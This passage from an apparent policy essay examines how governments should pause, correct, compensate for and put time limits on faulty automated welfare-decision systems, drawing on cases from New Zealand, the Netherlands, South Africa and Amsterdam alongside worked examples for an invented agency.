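Once a system is running, a pause threatens somebody's budget or reputation, and officials can always delay it by asking for more advice. Australia's employment department took almost ten months to pause its automatic cancellations after outside lawyers raised the problem. Pausing also gets harder over time, because the caseworkers who knew how to decide claims without the software may leave. The supplier's contract may also require the agency to pay for claims that the software does not process. The agency could test its fallback by deciding claims without the software for one day a year.

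Staff also need a way to reach whoever can order the pause. In 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development began checking each year whether about 330,000 people still qualified for their benefits. New Zealand Government (2025) had disclosed that the ministry would use automated decision-making for parts of these checks. Under Work and Income's *Mandatory Review for Disability Allowance*, the ministry suspends the allowance if the person has not responded by the review date, and cancels it after another eight weeks without a response.

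Pensioners who missed the deadline were supposed to keep their Winter Energy Payment, but the law did not include that exception. Payments for the season began on 28 April. According to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, a staff member asked on 30 April why the ministry had suspended some of them. Staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions, and each time the answer was that the system was working as the legislation required. Senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August, 15 weeks after the first query.

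This fault is harder to catch than the Australian one because the answer was correct. Reviewers who compared the suspensions with the statute would have passed every file. The ministry expected no pensioner to lose the winter payment this way, so it could have caught the fault with a different kind of threshold, an alarm triggered by the first such case.

A second fault came from a bad forecast. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) explains that officials expected a third of respondents to report a change of circumstances, but about 80% did. Staff fell behind, and the ministry suspended payments to people whose forms it had not yet read. A rule against suspending payments to anyone with an unread form would have prevented this, but it would have led to some overpayments while the backlog lasted.

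Labour's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026), an opposition press release from an election year, blames job cuts and a law that skipped the select committee stage, when the public can comment. A committee might have noticed the missing exception, but it would have been less likely to spot the wrong forecast of the ministry's workload.

### The harm of pausing and the harm of continuing

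A pause delays some payments, so the agency has to weigh those delays against the wrongful denials the software would make if it kept running. Suppose a caseworker needs half an hour for each claim that the software would have denied, and works 150 hours a month. The 20,000 claims would take 67 caseworkers a month. If the agency can spare only 40, they will decide 12,000 claims in the first month and leave 8,000 waiting, about 960 of them from people who are entitled to the money. If the software keeps running, it will wrongly deny 2,400 people in the same month, and most of them will never appeal.

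The pause is clearly better here, mainly because the software can still approve claims. Switching it off is a much closer decision. The agency would then need 333 caseworkers to decide all 100,000 claims. With 200, it would leave 40,000 claims waiting, about 33,000 of them from people entitled to payment. Switching the software off would prevent 2,400 wrongful denials but delay 33,000 payments, which makes sense only if a wrongful denial does roughly 14 times as much harm as a month's delay. It might, since a family that doesn't appeal can lose the benefit for years, but a month without income can also get a family evicted.

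The agency may be able to pause only the automatic denials that involve irregular wages. Twenty-two caseworkers could then handle the work and would prevent nearly nine in ten of the wrongful denials. The agency may have misread the pattern, though, so it should keep sampling the denials it still lets through.

Pausing other tools would have different effects. Without its fraud flag, the invented agency would let about 900 fraudulent claims a month go unflagged, though investigators could examine a random sample instead. A hospital that paused a tool for spotting urgent cases might leave a patient waiting. An agency therefore needs a separate threshold for pausing each system, and a separate fallback.

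### Finding 4,800 wrong denials among 40,000

Rechecking past cases can be quicker than the monthly test, because reviewers know which mistake they are looking for. Suppose each file takes half an hour and reviewers find every wrong denial. Suppose too that if the agency instead invited people to reapply, 30% of those wrongly denied and 10% of those correctly denied would do so. The 30% figure is generous, given that only 8% of denied claimants appeal.

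| Method | Files to decide | Staff-months | Wrong denials corrected | Wrong denials missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck everyone | 40,000 | 133 | 4,800 | None |
| Recheck people with irregular wages | 13,333 | 44 | 4,267 | 533, all with steady wages |
| Ask people to reapply | 4,960 | 17 | 1,440 | 3,360, often people who have moved, are ill or trust the first decision |

Asking people to reapply takes the least work in total, mostly because it leaves people out. Each corrected decision takes about 1.7 hours, slightly more than the 1.6 hours for rechecking by risk, because many of the people who reapply were never eligible. Reapplying also shifts work onto claimants. If the agency treats the new application as a new claim, those who succeed may lose the payments they were owed for earlier months.

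The agency should start by rechecking the highest-risk files. Rechecking the remaining 26,667 would take 25 hours of work for each wrong denial found, which could still be worthwhile for a benefit that lasts for years. Before deciding, the agency should recheck a random 600 of them. If 12 are wrong, the error rate is the 2% it expected, and it could offer to review the rest on request. If 40 are wrong, its theory about the cause is incomplete and it should recheck them all.

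New Zealand's ministry had to widen its search in this way. It first counted 14,862 pensioners and veterans who had wrongly lost winter payments, then found two groups it had missed, which brought the total to 16,270. Its ordinary reports could not show whom the backlog had harmed, so staff went through 51,000 files one by one. They found that delays had led to suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, with some people in both groups. The lack of data had also affected what the prime minister told Parliament. 1News' *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (2026) reports that he apologised but stood by his earlier statement that such suspensions had not happened, saying it was correct at the time.

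MSD published these results on 10 September, four weeks after its leaders learned of the winter payment problem, so a manual check of this size need not take years. But a search organised by type of error can miss other errors affecting the same person. The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’* describes an 84-year-old pensioner, Tom Evison, who lost his winter payment and his disability allowance through separate errors, so correcting only one would have left him short of money.

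The counts may also leave some people out. A fault had stopped the ministry's email alerts about new letters. Someone who didn't respond because they never saw the request lost payments for that reason, not because of the backlog. The published figures do not count these people separately.

### Repaying people and compensating them

The New Zealand ministry restarted the winter payments and corrected the amounts itself, and Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update* told people they did not need to do anything. People on a main benefit received an average of NZ$390 in back payments, with the highest payment close to NZ$3,000. The ministry paid no compensation on top of this because the law required it to pay only what it owed.

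Hickey (2026), in *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough*, objects that late payment does not restore people to where they would have been, since they may have run up bank fees and debts or missed their rent. This is hard to dispute when the people affected have no savings. But checking every overdraft fee could take an agency longer than correcting the original mistake.

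The Dutch government tried to avoid this problem with a flat payment. Its tax authority had ordered thousands of parents to repay entire childcare allowances, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors or an unfounded suspicion of fraud. The National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families in August 2017 and recommended compensation. The government did not promise every wronged parent €30,000 until December 2020, after journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry had exposed how many more families were affected.

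Parents had to register for the Dutch scheme, and nearly 70,000 people did so before it closed to new applicants at the end of 2023. The authority had to work out which of them it had wronged, and it accepted well over half. The flat sum covered more than some parents had lost, but those who had lost far more had to prove their losses in a second procedure. Many were still waiting in 2025, eight years after the Ombudsman's report. Children had no scheme of their own until 2022, and former partners had none until 2023. The scheme left out parents who missed the deadline, although the authority's own files should have helped to identify many of them.

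The invented agency could combine the two approaches. It would send everyone their arrears and a modest fixed sum for each month of delay, without requiring an application. People with larger losses could claim more, and the agency would have to answer within a set time. It should not count the arrears as new income, because that could make someone lose another benefit. Any time limit for claims should start on the day the person receives the letter, so that people the agency has not found do not lose their right to claim.

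### South Africa's appeal

Faults take much longer to correct when a government denies them. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to roughly eight million people with little or no income. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks their means against bank accounts and government databases, and the regulations gave priority to the bank check when the two disagreed. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for somebody else.

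The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. The High Court ruled for them on 23 January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judge, Twala (2025), held that the fully automated bank check was unfair, unreasonable and unconstitutional. Some of the most damaging evidence came from the government. SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports, and the state conceded that its appeal process was too narrow because rejected applicants could not submit new evidence. Both sides also agreed that between 10% and 15% of approved applicants went unpaid each month.

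The figures on wrongful rejections are less certain. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the new rules took effect in April 2022, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the checks did not cause the whole fall. The applicants cited a 2021 research report's estimate that the database checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million. The estimate predates the 2022 rules and rests partly on officials' descriptions of how old the data was.

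The government appealed on 13 February 2025. The appeal suspended the ruling and left the government free to expand its digital checks in the meantime (Daily Maverick, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not given judgment on 25 November, and that the government was holding back a permanent replacement for the grant until it did. If the bank check has wrongly rejected someone every month since the High Court's ruling, that person has lost R8,140.

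The Treasury's main argument is cost. It warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. But the High Court also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit, which is separate from whether the checks apply the existing limit correctly. Paying R370 a month to all 4.5 million people in the 2021 estimate, who already qualified, would cost about R20 billion a year, which is still a lot of money but a seventh of the Treasury's figure.

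The government did not need a court ruling to let rejected applicants submit a payslip or explain a deposit. The Treasury had told the High Court that the government could amend the appeal rules to allow this. People the checks have already rejected are the most likely to be left out. The groups asked the court to change the rules for applications and payments but did not ask for a review of past rejections, so even a final victory may bring these applicants nothing for the months they lost.

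### Permission that expires

A pause depends on someone noticing a fault and acting on it. An expiry clause ends a system's authority on a fixed date unless the agency produces evidence for renewing it. The people who want to keep the system then have to justify it, whereas in South Africa critics had to go to court.

A pilot can serve the same purpose if it ends on time. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation of the project by Guo, Geiger and Braun. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, and the developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at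 choosing whom to investigate. The city dropped the project that November.

Amsterdam took months to act on its evidence, compared with years in the Dutch childcare case. The change affected few people because the model had never gone into routine use, although applicants it wrongly flagged during the pilot could still face an undeserved investigation. The AI Now Institute takes the case as a sign that harm persists even with the best methods for reducing bias, and wants local governments to avoid such systems. The case is at least as good an argument for testing systems in a pilot with real claims, a fixed end date and officials willing to stop.

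For the invented agency, the law could let the software deny claims for one year at a time. A year of monthly tests covers 2,400 denials, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 0.9 points. The legislature might renew the permission only if the top of the estimated range is below 6%, no sampled group has an error rate above 8%, and the agency has finished correcting any earlier fault. The legislature should decide two months before the permission ends, to give the agency time to prepare caseworkers.

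An expiry date may be extended routinely. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 as a temporary measure and has extended it to March 2028. Ending it without a replacement would leave about eight million people without the money, so the expiry date puts little pressure on anyone. An expiry clause for software would fail in the same way if expiry stopped all payments, so it should end only the software's power to refuse claims.

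Even then, somebody has to decide the 20,000 claims a month that the software would have denied. If the invented agency has let its caseworkers go, legislators will have to choose between a faulty system and a growing queue, and will probably renew the system. The same law should therefore require the agency to keep enough trained staff to run the fallback, and the software's budget should include their cost from the start.
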